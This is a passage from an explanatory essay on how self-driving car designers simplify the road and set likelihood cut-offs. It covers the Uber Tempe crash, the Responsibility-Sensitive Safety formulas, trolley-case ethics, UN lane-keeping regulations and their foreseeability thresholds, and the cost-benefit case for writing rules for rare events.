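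NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* notes that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". This was a serious gap, but filling it might not have been enough, because the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, so a goal assigned to pedestrians would not have applied to her.

The more damaging assumption was that a reclassified object was a new one. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road from left to right. A line through her successive positions would have led into the car's lane, whether the software classed her as a vehicle, a bicycle or a pedestrian. But each time the software changed her class, it lost those positions and predicted her path from the goal assumed for the new class, which for a bicycle was to ride along the lane.

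Uber later fixed both faults. The updated software kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and it could give a pedestrian the goal of crossing anywhere. When Uber replayed the crash in simulation, the newer version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and braked in time. That version included other changes, so the simulation cannot show how much each fix contributed.

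The case left out was already familiar to Uber. Its test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Its operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing away from crossings, and the company trained them to expect it. In a single day that June, the city counted 66 pedestrians along about 150 metres of the road, although a concert nearby had probably raised the number. An idealisation can exclude a common case as easily as a rare one, because making an idealisation does not require estimating a probability.

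The emergency design depended on another idealisation, that the employee would be watching the road. She was streaming a television programme on her phone and had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time. The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might also have prevented the crash or made it less severe, but Uber had switched it off during tests because the Volvo's radar could interfere with Uber's.

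### Limits on what other drivers will do

Even when the software has correctly identified a road user's class and goal, it still has to assume how sharply that person will turn, speed up or brake. The rule for following distance discussed earlier kept a car far enough back to stop even if the vehicle ahead stopped instantly. Few drivers leave a gap that long, and on a busy motorway other cars would keep moving into it.

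In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed a less demanding rule as part of their Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model. All three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology. The model starts from the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Reasonable care has to allow some assumptions about other people, and the model expresses those assumptions as numbers.

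For two cars travelling in the same direction, the smallest safe gap is

$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r\,\rho + \frac{1}{2}a_{\text{accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{own}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{ahead}}} \right]_+$$

$v_r$ is the speed of the car behind, $v_f$ is the speed of the car in front, and $\rho$ is the time the car behind takes to respond. During that time it might accelerate at up to $a_{\text{accel}}$. It then brakes at no less than $a_{\text{own}}$, while the car in front brakes at no more than $a_{\text{ahead}}$. The plus sign after the bracket means a negative result counts as zero.

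The first two terms give the distance the follower covers before it brakes, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the distance the car in front needs to stop.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h). The follower takes 0.5 seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared in that time, and then brakes at 5. The rule assumes that the car in front brakes at no more than 8. The safe gap in metres is

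$$12.50 + 0.25 + 67.60 - 39.06 = 41.29$$

Now suppose that the car in front hits an overturned lorry and stops dead. The 39 metres that the formula allowed for its braking disappear. In the worst case that the rule allows, the follower travels 12.75 metres before it starts to brake, by which time it is doing 26 metres per second and has 28.54 metres left. It reaches the wreck at

$$\sqrt{26^2 - 2 \times 5 \times 28.54} \approx 19.8 \text{ metres per second}$$

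or about 71 km/h, although it has obeyed the rule throughout.

A smaller breach of the assumption does less harm. If the car in front brakes at 10 instead of 8, the follower hits it at about 32 km/h in the same worst case. In practice the follower might not hit it at all, because the rule's assumptions about the follower are pessimistic. A follower that held its speed for the half-second and then braked at 8 would stop with about 21 metres to spare. But it would still hit a car that stopped instantly, at about 46 km/h, so caution in one assumption can make up for only some of the optimism in another.

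Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that if the car in front brakes harder than the assumed maximum, their proof no longer holds and there might be an accident. The car behind cannot know how good the other car's brakes are. Raising the assumed maximum makes the rule hold in more cases but also makes the car drive more cautiously. With no maximum, the car behind must treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, and the gap in the example grows from 41 metres to 80. If each car is 5 metres long, a lane that could carry about 1,940 cars an hour would then carry about 1,050. Because the choice trades safety against the flow of traffic, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulation to set the numbers.

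A mathematical proof still depends on the model's simplifications. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a proof, made with the theorem prover KeYmaera X, that cars obeying the model's car-following rules do not collide. But the proof assumes the limit on braking, so it does not apply to the car that hits the lorry. The same project also produced monitors, which seem more useful for finding where an idealisation fails because they test the proof's premises against the behaviour of simulated cars.

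The engineering standard IEEE 2846, published in 2022, defines a minimum set of reasonably foreseeable assumptions about how other road users move, which a vehicle's safety model has to take into account. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that the standard leaves regulators or manufacturers to refine these assumptions further, including how they should change with the operational design domain. According to *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026), the standard has no procedure for checking that a vehicle conforms, and it does not guarantee that two conforming vehicles will be safe with each other.

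Someone still has to supply the numerical limits. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) followed the standard's method in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* and took their limits from recorded traffic. This is better than guessing, but a recording shows only what people did while the cameras were running. Unless it includes a crash, it will not show a car stopping instantly.

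Limits on speed and braking also leave out things drivers do well. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022) criticises Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, along with two driver models that regulators used, for assuming that a driver either does nothing or brakes fully. A careful driver who sees trouble developing will slow down gently and early, and may never reach the emergency the models describe.

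### Making planning computable

After software has classified the objects around it and assumed limits on their behaviour, it still has to choose an action without complete information about the scene. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, argued that self-driving cars would most probably choose actions using a partially observed Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the decision-maker has complete information about the current state of its surroundings, as a chess player can see every piece. A self-driving car lacks this information because a parked van may hide a child, sensors have a limited range, and the scene changes while the computer is processing it.

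A planner in this position works with a belief, which is a probability for each state that the world might be in. After taking an action $a$ and receiving an observation $o$, it updates its belief $b$ to a new belief $b'$:

$$b'(s') \propto P(o \mid s', a) \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

The sum gives the predicted probability that the world has moved to a new state $s'$, taking into account each earlier state $s$ it could have been in. The factor in front of the sum gives more weight to new states in which the observation is more likely.

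Suppose the software gives a pedestrian at the kerb a 20% chance of intending to cross. She then turns her head towards the road, as do 60% of people who intend to cross and 20% of those who don't. If her intention has stayed the same, the chance that she intends to cross rises to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.16), or 43%.

A policy assigns an action to every possible belief, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected reward over time. Finding it is very difficult because a plan must include a response to every observation that might come next. With three possible actions and four possible observations, there are 3 plans that last one step, 243 that last two, and more than 10 billion that last three. A car that updates its plan several times a second needs to look much further ahead than three steps.

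Roff explains that researchers cope by making assumptions about the world or by searching for a good policy instead of the best one. With either approach, they give up the guarantee that the vehicle will act in the best possible way.

Some of these shortcuts are approximations, such as ending the search when more work could improve the plan only slightly. Others are idealisations. A well-known one assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after the next action. This makes the calculation far quicker, but it gives no value to finding anything out. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) describes a Google patent in which a car is stuck behind a large truck that hides the traffic light. Moving left would reveal the light, at a small risk of being hit. A planner using the shortcut would never move left just to see the light, because the shortcut assumes that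 the light's colour will be clear after the next action anyway.

Roff was writing in 2018, and companies such as Waymo now rely more on trained networks than on an explicit search through beliefs, but the networks still act on incomplete information. Much of the simplifying now happens during training, when engineers decide how simulated pedestrians behave and what they reward the software for.

### Trolley cases as idealised ethics

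Philosophers who write about crashes also work with simplified roads. The best-known example comes from Philippa Foot, who imagined the driver of a runaway trolley (a tram) heading for five workmen. The five will die unless the driver steers onto another track, where one man will die. In a version for self-driving cars, the car can continue and kill five pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger.

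*Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) defines a trolley case by four conditions. The car must choose one of two actions, the outcome of each is known, each distributes benefits and burdens among at least two parties, and the parties' interests cannot all be satisfied. Such cases usually leave out who caused the danger and who would be liable for the harm.

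In O'Neill's terms, outcomes known for certain and a choice of only two actions are idealisations, because real crashes have neither. Leaving out liability is an abstraction, because it says nothing false about who was to blame. But if a designer turns the verdict on such a case into a rule for all crashes, the designer assumes that blame makes no difference, just as leaving out grip meant assuming a dry road.

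Goodall illustrates the uncertainty that the idealisations remove. A car deciding whether to change lanes might be 90% confident that there is a pedestrian on the pavement ahead, put the chance that she will run into the road at 70%, and be 98% certain that its blind spot is clear. There may also be a third option. A car in a tunnel with a child in front of it could swerve as far as possible without touching the wall, which might leave the child enough room to escape. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubts that the dilemma can arise at all. He argues that a car going slowly enough to make a meaningful choice can usually avoid the collision, and one going too fast to avoid it probably lacks the control to choose a victim.

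In 2016, Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids made three objections to comparing self-driving car crashes with trolley cases. First, the person in a trolley case decides alone and on the spot, whereas many people decide in advance how a self-driving car will behave, and they can take far more into account. Second, trolley cases set aside moral and legal responsibility, which people deciding about real crashes cannot do. Third, the outcomes in trolley cases are certain, but real crashes involve risk, and Nyholm and Smids wrote that reasoning about risk is "categorically different from reasoning about known facts and certain outcomes".

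The crash in Tempe supports the second objection. The NTSB found that Herzberg had broken Arizona law by crossing where she did, that the employee was distracted and that Uber's safety culture was inadequate. Anyone judging who should have borne the risk that night has to decide how much those facts matter.

Keeling replies that a case can be relevant even if it never happens. The ideal gas law describes particles that take up no space and collide without losing energy. No such gas exists, but the law predicts fairly well how real gases behave. He thinks trolley cases likewise isolate the features of an action that affect whether it is right.

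Keeling's example is a motorcyclist who is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A self-driving car can either brake and let the motorcycle kill the pedestrians, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing him but saving them. If minimising harm were all that mattered, the car would be obliged to kill him. Keeling thinks it is permissible to brake, so something besides the amount of harm must matter, perhaps the difference between killing people and allowing them to die. The example works as an argument against the claim that a car should consider only the total harm, even if such a skid is unlikely.

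The comparison with gases is weaker than it looks. Physicists can measure how far a real gas departs from the ideal one, and they know that the ideal gas law becomes inaccurate at high pressure. Nobody has a comparable measure of how much a real crash can differ from a trolley case before the verdict about that case stops applying. The philosophers John Basl and Jeff Behrends have examined the separate question of whether designers may neglect such dilemmas because they are improbable.

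Keeling answers the objection about risk by adding the uncertainty back. Let $\omega_1, \dots, \omega_n$ be the ways the world might be, such as one in which a pedestrian steps out and one in which she does not. The car gives each a probability, $cr(\omega_i)$. Each action leads to an outcome $x_i$ in each of these worlds, with a moral value $u(x_i)$. On the standard theory, the car should choose the action with the highest value of

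$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} cr(\omega_i)\, u(x_i)$$

Trolley cases help settle $u$, the value of each outcome, and the probabilities enter the calculation separately. Keeling argues that there is no point in calculating expected value until someone has decided what is valuable.

The method might apply to the motorcyclist as follows. Suppose now that hitting him has a 10% chance of killing him, while braking has a 30% chance that the motorcycle will kill one pedestrian. If killing someone is $k$ times as bad as allowing a death, the car should hit him only if $0.1k$ is less than 0.3, which means $k$ must be below 3. Cases with certain outcomes can help estimate $k$. Someone who would have the car kill the motorcyclist to save five people, but not to save two, must put $k$ between 2 and 5.

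This is a good answer to the claim that trolley cases are irrelevant to risky decisions, but it assumes that $k$ is the same at every probability, so that a 1% chance of killing someone is exactly one-hundredth as bad as killing them. People may reasonably reject that assumption. They might think that a rule against killing applies fully when death is nearly certain and hardly at all when the risk is tiny, as it is whenever a car passes a cyclist. Goodall similarly suggests that the value placed on a life should rise steeply as death becomes more likely. Trolley cases cannot settle this, because every probability in them is 0 or 1. Keeling defines outcomes broadly, so he could count imposing a risk as part of the outcome, but he would then need cases that involve risk to decide how bad imposing it is. Nyholm and Smids's objection therefore still holds in a narrower form.

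Keeling also accepts that trolley cases cannot provide the whole answer. He considers it a mistake to feed them into an algorithm that tells a car whom to hit, partly because no car would have the knowledge that such an algorithm needs. He would use them to work out what matters morally, and let engineers, philosophers and others apply the results during design. Nyholm has come to a fairly similar view. In *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (2023), he argues that comparing crashes with trolley cases is useful even where the comparison fails, because listing the differences helps to show what matters in real crashes.

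Roff's main complaint is about time, and adding probabilities does not address it. A trolley case contains a single decision, but a car makes a long series of them, each of which changes the options that remain. In Tempe, the situation came closest to a trolley case 1.2 seconds before the impact, when Uber's software could no longer steer around Herzberg or stop in time. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software began braking almost three seconds earlier than that.

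## Where the likelihood cut-off is set

Besides simplifying the road, designers leave out cases they consider too unlikely. Some of these cut-offs appear in regulations, usually in words instead of numbers. Others come from engineering choices that do not look like choices about probability, such as where a car may drive or what confidence level is required before it brakes.

### Collisions that a lane-keeping system must avoid

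The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions for approving automated lane-keeping systems, which can drive a car at up to 130 km/h without further input from the driver, who must take over when alerted. The systems may operate only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic, in practice motorways and similar roads. Under the regulation, the system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable".

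The words "foreseeable" and "preventable" exclude different collisions. A collision is foreseeable if it is likely enough that a designer should have expected it, and preventable if a good driver could have avoided it. Hitting a tyre lying in the lane is foreseeable and usually preventable, while hitting a lorry that bursts through the central barrier just ahead may be neither. The regulation has a formula for deciding whether a collision is preventable when a slower car cuts in, but it doesn't say how probable a collision must be to count as foreseeable.

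The formula uses the time to collision (TTC), which is the gap between the cars divided by the difference in their speeds. The system must avoid a crash if

$$\text{TTC} > \frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \times 6} + 0.35$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the difference in speed in metres per second and the answer is in seconds. The measurement applies at the moment when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres past the lane marking. The other car must also hold its speed, and its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that moment.

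The first term comes from the braking distance. A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs $v_{\text{rel}}^2/(2 \times 6)$ metres to lose the difference in speed, and dividing by $v_{\text{rel}}$ turns that distance into a time. The extra 0.35 seconds allows for a short delay. With a difference of 10 metres per second, the threshold is 0.83 + 0.35, or about 1.18 seconds, which is a gap of 11.8 metres.

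| Difference in speed | Threshold time to collision | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 m/s (18 km/h) | 0.77 s | 3.8 m |
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 1.18 s | 11.8 m |
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 1.60 s | 24.0 m |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 2.02 s | 40.3 m |

Of the two cut-ins worked out earlier, the formula requires the system to avoid a crash only in the harmless one, where the time to collision was 3.6 seconds and the threshold was 0.8 seconds. In the emergency, the time to collision was 0.7 seconds, below the threshold of 1.3 seconds.

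Below the threshold, the system still has to respond. The regulation allows for the possibility that the system may not fully succeed in minimising the risk, but forbids it to switch itself off or change its control strategy unreasonably.

This limit is based on difficulty, but it implies a probability. Cars sometimes cut in with a gap of 11 metres and a speed difference of 10 metres per second. By setting the limit at 11.8 metres, regulators accepted that some of those cut-ins would end in a crash, but they did not say how many.

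### Two simulated drivers and 38 near-crashes

The regulation's more general benchmark for what is preventable is what a "competent and careful" human driver could avoid. An annex describes two mathematical models of such a driver, and regulators can take guidance from either. Both cover cut-ins, sudden braking by the car ahead, and the car ahead leaving the lane to reveal an obstacle. Engineers simulate a scenario with one of these models driving, and if it crashes, the scenario counts as unpreventable.

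One model, the CCDM, does not respond to a car in the next lane until the car's centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of that lane, because drivers normally wander by about that much. It then allows 0.4 seconds for perceiving the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, which it does only if the time to collision is under 2 seconds. Deceleration builds up over 0.6 seconds to about 7.6 metres per second squared.

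The other model, the Fuzzy Safety Model (FSM), predicts whether a car moving sideways will enter the vehicle's path. It scores the danger between 0 and 1 and brakes in proportion, at up to 4 metres per second squared when the gap is uncomfortable and up to 6 in an emergency.

The two models can behave very differently in the same traffic. Suppose a car is travelling at 90 km/h, and another car doing 54 km/h starts to move into its lane 70 metres ahead. By the regulation's formulas, the FSM would brake at about 2.1 m/s². The CCDM would not brake yet, because the time to collision is 7 seconds. If both cars kept their speed, the CCDM would start braking only when the gap had shrunk to 20 metres.

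Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both models on 38 real cut-ins that had nearly ended in a crash. The recordings came from an American study of more than 3,000 volunteer drivers. The researchers reconstructed each event, removed the human driver's braking so the car held its speed, and let each model take over. With no reaction, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

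The CCDM braked in 34 events. In 27 of those it braked later than the human, and the median delay across the 34 was half a second. It crashed three times, each time when the other car was moving sideways fast. The model's reaction time stays the same however urgent the situation is. The FSM never crashed. It braked earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 events, with a median lead of 0.7 seconds, and in one event it braked for a car that was still two lanes away.

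The human drivers had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers studied near-crashes, events in which the humans had avoided a crash. The advantage was probably small, since only three of the 685 events they started from were crashes. Two-thirds of the drivers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think the sample was closer to average or slightly worse drivers than to careful ones, so a model of a careful driver ought to do at least as well. The exact percentages are less certain, because there were only 38 events and the selection left out cases where the driver steered away instead of braking.

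Which crashes count as preventable depends on which model an authority prefers. If the authority relies on the CCDM, it will class some crashes that ordinary people avoid as unpreventable, and a system that has those crashes could still be approved. The FSM may err the other way. It slows down for small wobbles that a sensible driver would ignore, so it may avoid a later swerve that no real driver could have avoided. A lane-keeping system would then have to do better than a careful human.

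### Putting a number on "reasonably foreseeable"

Deciding whether a scenario is "reasonably foreseeable" requires a probability, and de Gelder and Op den Camp (2022) proposed a way to estimate it in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*. They start with the scenario types in the system's operational design domain. They count how often each type occurs per hour of recorded driving and estimate how its details vary, such as the gap a car leaves when it cuts in. They then look for a range of values wide enough that the chance of meeting a scenario outside it in one hour of driving is below a chosen threshold. They treat everything inside the range as reasonably foreseeable.

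If scenarios of one type occur independently at a rate of $\lambda$ per hour, and a share $q$ of them falls outside the range, the condition is

$$1 - e^{-\lambda q} < \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the threshold. For small thresholds this means that $q$ must be less than about $\varepsilon/\lambda$. With five cut-ins an hour and a threshold of 1%, the range has to include all but 0.2% of cut-ins.

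De Gelder and Op den Camp tried the method on 63 hours of driving with a threshold of 1% per hour. By that standard, a driver need not foresee a car cutting in closer than 0.81 metres, or approaching a stationary vehicle at 139 km/h or more. The driver also need not foresee the car ahead slowing down at more than 5.47 metres per second squared.

That last figure is a strong reason to think 1% is too high. Cars can brake much harder than 5.47 metres per second squared, and drivers do in emergencies. Regulation 157 requires a lane-keeping system to avoid hitting a car ahead that brakes as hard as it can, unless that car has just cut in and left too little room. A definition of "foreseeable" that left out emergency stops would excuse failures the same regulation forbids.

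De Gelder and Op den Camp chose 1% for illustration and suggest that a much lower threshold may suit large fleets. At 1% per hour, a car would meet a scenario outside the range about once in 100 hours. A fleet of 4,000 cars, roughly the size of Waymo's, would meet about 400 such scenarios a day if each car drove for ten hours. A threshold of 0.0025% per hour would reduce that to about one a day.

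Sixty-three hours of data are too few to work out the range for such a threshold. Even at 1% per hour, 63 hours should contain only 0.63 scenarios outside the range, so the limit lies close to the most extreme value on record or beyond it. At 0.0025%, it would take 40,000 hours of driving to expect one scenario outside the range. The researchers estimated the distribution by placing a small bump over each recorded value and adding the bumps together, a method called kernel density estimation. Past the last recorded value, the estimate depends heavily on how wide the bumps are. The threshold itself, like $p_{\text{new}}$ in the coupon collector calculation, has to come from somewhere other than the data.

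To assess what is "preventable", de Gelder and Op den Camp put a simulated driver through scenarios drawn from the same distributions. They ran extra simulations of the dangerous scenarios, because otherwise almost no runs would have ended in a crash, and corrected the results for this. The driver crashed in about one in 4,100 cases where the car ahead slowed down, one in 310 cut-ins, and one in 21 million approaches to a slower vehicle.

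The cut-in figure looks too high for a skilled driver. If someone cut in only once an hour, this driver would crash every 310 hours, and real people crash far less often. De Gelder and Op den Camp acknowledge that the results depend strongly on the driver model, which they kept simple. Their method still makes the disagreement visible, because it gives a developer and an authority a specific figure to argue about, such as 1%, instead of the word "reasonably".

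### What the 2026 UN regulations ask for instead

In June 2026 UNECE's vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists the two texts as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority approves a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. The global technical regulation can also serve countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

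The process continues after the forum's vote. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to Regulation 185, which will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News had expected the rules to enter into force in about a month. The technical regulation has to go through each country's own national process, according to *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

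According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March 2026 that the drafts of both texts depended more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. A safety case is a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system is safe enough. The manufacturer writes it, and the authority or an assessor reviews it. The law firm Sidley examined the January draft of the technical regulation in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) and found general requirements, such as that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but no quantitative performance requirements.

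The benchmark is again a competent and careful human driver, but manufacturers do not have to use a set model of that driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal under which manufacturers would explain how they determine what such a driver would do, and no approach would be considered better than another. The forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

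In effect, the regulators have let the manufacturer set the cut-off, provided it can defend its choice. This is probably unavoidable for robotaxis. The cut-in formula covers one scenario type on one kind of road, and a city contains too many types for regulators to write a formula for each. A manufacturer can also lower its cut-off as its fleet gathers data, without waiting for a treaty amendment. But two manufacturers can now defend different cut-offs for the same street, and a reviewer with no number to check against must judge whether each argument is good.

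### The edge of the design domain

A company can also exclude a case by not operating its cars where that case occurs. If a robotaxi's operating domain leaves out snow, its designers don't need rules for driving through snow, but the car must still be able to detect snow and stop. This is often the safest choice available. The car may still encounter snow, because the weather can change during a trip.

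Suppose a company suspends its service on any day when the forecast chance of snow is 5% or more. This operating procedure is also a likelihood cut-off. If the company runs its cars on 100 days with a 3% chance of snow, it should expect snow on about three of those days.

Pedestrians on motorways are a similar case. Regulation 157 confines lane-keeping systems to roads where pedestrians are banned, but people still walk on them after breakdowns and crashes. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the system must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 km/h, near the middle of the car's path. At higher speeds it needs only "strategies to reduce the potential for a collision". The full duty therefore ends well below normal motorway speeds, which make stopping harder but also put pedestrians in more danger.

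The regulation also defines an "unplanned event" as one that is unknown in advance but assumed to be "very likely in happening", and that requires the driver to take over. The examples include roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings and a load falling from a truck. A falling load is unlikely on any one trip but close to certain over the life of a large fleet, so the phrase makes sense only over the longer period. A likelihood cut-off therefore has little meaning unless it states the period as well as the probability.

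### Residual risk under ISO 21448

ISO 21448, the standard for dangers that arise without any malfunction, allows for some risk remaining after development. The developer sets an acceptance criterion (the amount of remaining risk it considers tolerable) and a validation target (the amount of evidence needed to show that the system meets that criterion). The standard does not specify how much risk is tolerable. A developer might aim for no more risk than human drivers pose, or for the lowest risk that is reasonably practicable.

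The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles gave one death per ten million hours of operation as an indicative figure, not a requirement. By the earlier approximation of 3 divided by the probability, a fleet would need to run for 30 million hours without a death to demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence. At an average of 50 km/h, that is 1.5 billion kilometres, more than four times the driverless distance Waymo has reported.

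A figure like this covers all dangers together, so the cut-off for any one of them depends on how the developer divides the total. If there are 1,000 kinds of fatal event with equal shares, each may cause at most one death in ten billion hours. Listing 10,000 kinds would make each share ten times smaller. Finer categories also changed what counted as complete in the motorway catalogues.

An overall limit also allows some cases to get worse. The United Nations text for lane-keeping systems defines unreasonable risk as an increase in the "overall level of risk" compared with a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle. If careful drivers would cause ten deaths over some distance, a system that prevented eight of them but caused three new ones, in odd situations that any human would have handled, would pass with a total of five. The definition would not require its developer to fix the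 failures behind the three new deaths.

### Alarm filters and training data

Sensors sometimes detect things that are not there, and a car that braked hard for every false detection would endanger the people behind it. Driving software therefore filters detections before acting on them. Uber's one-second delay was a crude filter of this kind. The CCDM applies another when it ignores up to 0.375 metres of wandering.

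A filter can exclude a rare hazard even if nobody specified that hazard for exclusion. Suppose a detector raises an alarm for 99% of real hazards and for 0.1% of harmless scenes. If a hazard is present in one scene in 100, an alarm is correct 91% of the time. If it is present in one scene in 100,000, an alarm is correct only about 1% of the time. Software that brakes only when the probability of a hazard is at least 50% will stop for the common hazard but not the rare one, even though the detector detects both equally well.

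Engineers can avoid this by taking the harm into account. If missing a hazard is 1,000 times as bad as braking for nothing, the car should brake whenever the probability is above about 0.1%. It would then stop for the rare hazard too, but it would also make roughly 100 needless stops for every necessary one. Passengers would notice those stops, and some would cause collisions, so a company has good reasons to raise the threshold again.

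The cut-off is harder to find in a learned policy. Training typically adjusts a network to reduce its average error over all the examples, so the rarer an event is in the examples, the less it affects training. If one example in a million shows a person lying in the road, the network can get every such example wrong with almost no effect on its average error. Training therefore does little to correct these errors, even though no engineer decided to ignore people lying in the road.

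The usual remedy is to simulate more of the rare events or give the recorded ones extra weight, but somebody has to decide how much. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in one recorded scene in 1,000, and engineers include each of those scenes 100 times, so that there are 100 such scenes for every 999 others. Unless the engineers corrected for the change, a network that learned its probabilities from this mixture would estimate the chance of someone stepping out at about 9% instead of 0.1%, and the car would keep slowing down for people who were only waiting.

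### When a detailed rule pays for itself

There is an economic reason for having a cut-off at all, which the legal economist Louis Kaplow set out for ordinary law in *Rules versus Standards* (1992). Legislators can work out in advance what drivers must do, for instance by setting a speed limit, or they can ban unreasonable speed and leave courts to decide what that means. The speed limit costs more to write, because someone has to study the matter first, but the vaguer standard costs more each time someone applies it. Kaplow concluded that detailed rules are worth their cost when the same situation comes up often, and that a standard is usually cheaper for situations that are rare or differ a lot from one another.

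The same reasoning gives a break-even frequency for a rule in a car. Let $p$ be the number of events per mile, $N$ the miles that the fleet will drive, $h$ the harm per event and $r$ the share of that harm that the rule prevents. The rule prevents harm worth $pNhr$. If it costs $c$ to write and test, it pays for itself when $p$ is above

$$p^* = \frac{c}{N h r}$$

Suppose the rule costs \$2 million, the fleet will drive a billion miles, each event does \$10 million of harm, and the rule prevents half of it. Then

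$$p^* = \frac{2 \times 10^6}{10^9 \times 10^7 \times 0.5} = 4 \times 10^{-10}$$

or one event in 2.5 billion miles. The rule is worth writing even for an event that the fleet will probably never meet. A fleet ten times larger lowers the break-even point tenfold, to one event in 25 billion miles, because writing the rule costs the same however many cars use it. A large operator should therefore cover rarer cases than a small one, and a company that is growing should keep going back to cases it once dropped. (Whether money is the right measure for decisions about people's lives is a separate, moral question.)

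No fleet of this size could measure such a frequency, because it would have to drive 7.5 billion miles to have a 95% chance of seeing the event even once. Designers would have to estimate $p$ from other evidence, such as police records of crashes among human drivers. An estimate ten times too low could lead them to drop a rule worth writing.

The break-even point also depends on what the car would do without the rule. If its fallback of braking to a stop prevents 40% of the harm, a rule that prevents 50% adds only 10 percentage points. With $r$ at 0.1, the break-even point becomes one event in 500 million miles, so a good fallback justifies leaving out more cases. A less respectable reason for leaving out more cases is that the company may not pay for all the harm. If it expects to bear a quarter of the cost, and counts only that quarter, it will set the cut-off at one event in 625 million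 miles instead of 2.5 billion.

The formula omits the harm that a rule does when the car applies it by mistake. If this happens $f$ times per mile and costs $g$ each time, the break-even frequency becomes

$$p^* = \frac{c}{N h r} + \frac{f g}{h r}$$

The second term does not shrink as the fleet grows, because mistakes increase with the miles driven. Suppose the rule makes the car brake hard unnecessarily once in a million miles, at an average cost of \$5,000. If the other values stay as they were originally, the second term is $10^{-9}$, and no fleet, however large, should use the rule for an event rarer than one in a billion miles. At that point, a more accurate detector would do more good than a larger fleet.

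Whether a case passes the test also depends on how broadly it is defined. Suppose there are 100 kinds of unusual debris, each of which a car meets once in 100 billion miles. Using the figures from the original example, a separate \$2 million rule for any one kind would fail the test by a factor of 40, so a team that assessed the kinds one at a time would reject every rule. Together, however, the 100 kinds turn up once in a billion miles, and a single rule for all of them, at the same cost and with the same effect, would pass.

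## Whether ignoring unlikely cases can be justified

The break-even calculation compared the cost of a rule with the harm it would prevent, both in money. A more respectable defence of the likelihood cut-off is based on lives. It has three premises: engineers have limited time, testing capacity and training data; work on rare cases can make a car worse at common ones; and the best design is the one that leads to the fewest deaths and injuries overall. If all three are true, leaving out some rare cases saves lives.

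Designers have limited effort to spend and must leave something out, but it doesn't follow that they should leave out the rarest cases. A common scrape in slow traffic may matter less than a rare collision with a school bus. Including rare cases sometimes makes ordinary driving worse, but whether it does is an empirical question. In the earlier example of overweighted training data, a network that sees too many pedestrians stepping into the road slows down for people who are only waiting. The premise about the fewest deaths is a moral one, and the people endangered by the omitted cases have the most reason to reject it.

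### Two programmers and one training set

In *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, Basl and Behrends imagine two programmers arguing about how much of the training data should show crashes in which the car cannot avoid harming someone. The first wants to train the car for the situations it is most likely to meet, since it will hardly ever be in such a crash. The second replies that it is extremely important for the car to do the right thing in those crashes. The first answers that training the car heavily on them could make it less safe in typical driving, or even make such crashes more frequent.

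Basl and Behrends then suppose that both programmers want to save as many lives as possible, and reached this principle by thinking about a trolley case. The first programmer can argue that training the car only to avoid trolley-like crashes would save the most lives, even though the principle seems to require training it never to steer into a larger group to spare a smaller one. The resulting car might kill five people instead of one in a very narrow range of cases. The second programmer might regret this but still agree, because more training on trolley-like crashes would cause additional deaths elsewhere. The principle would then forbid training the car for the same crash that made the principle seem right.

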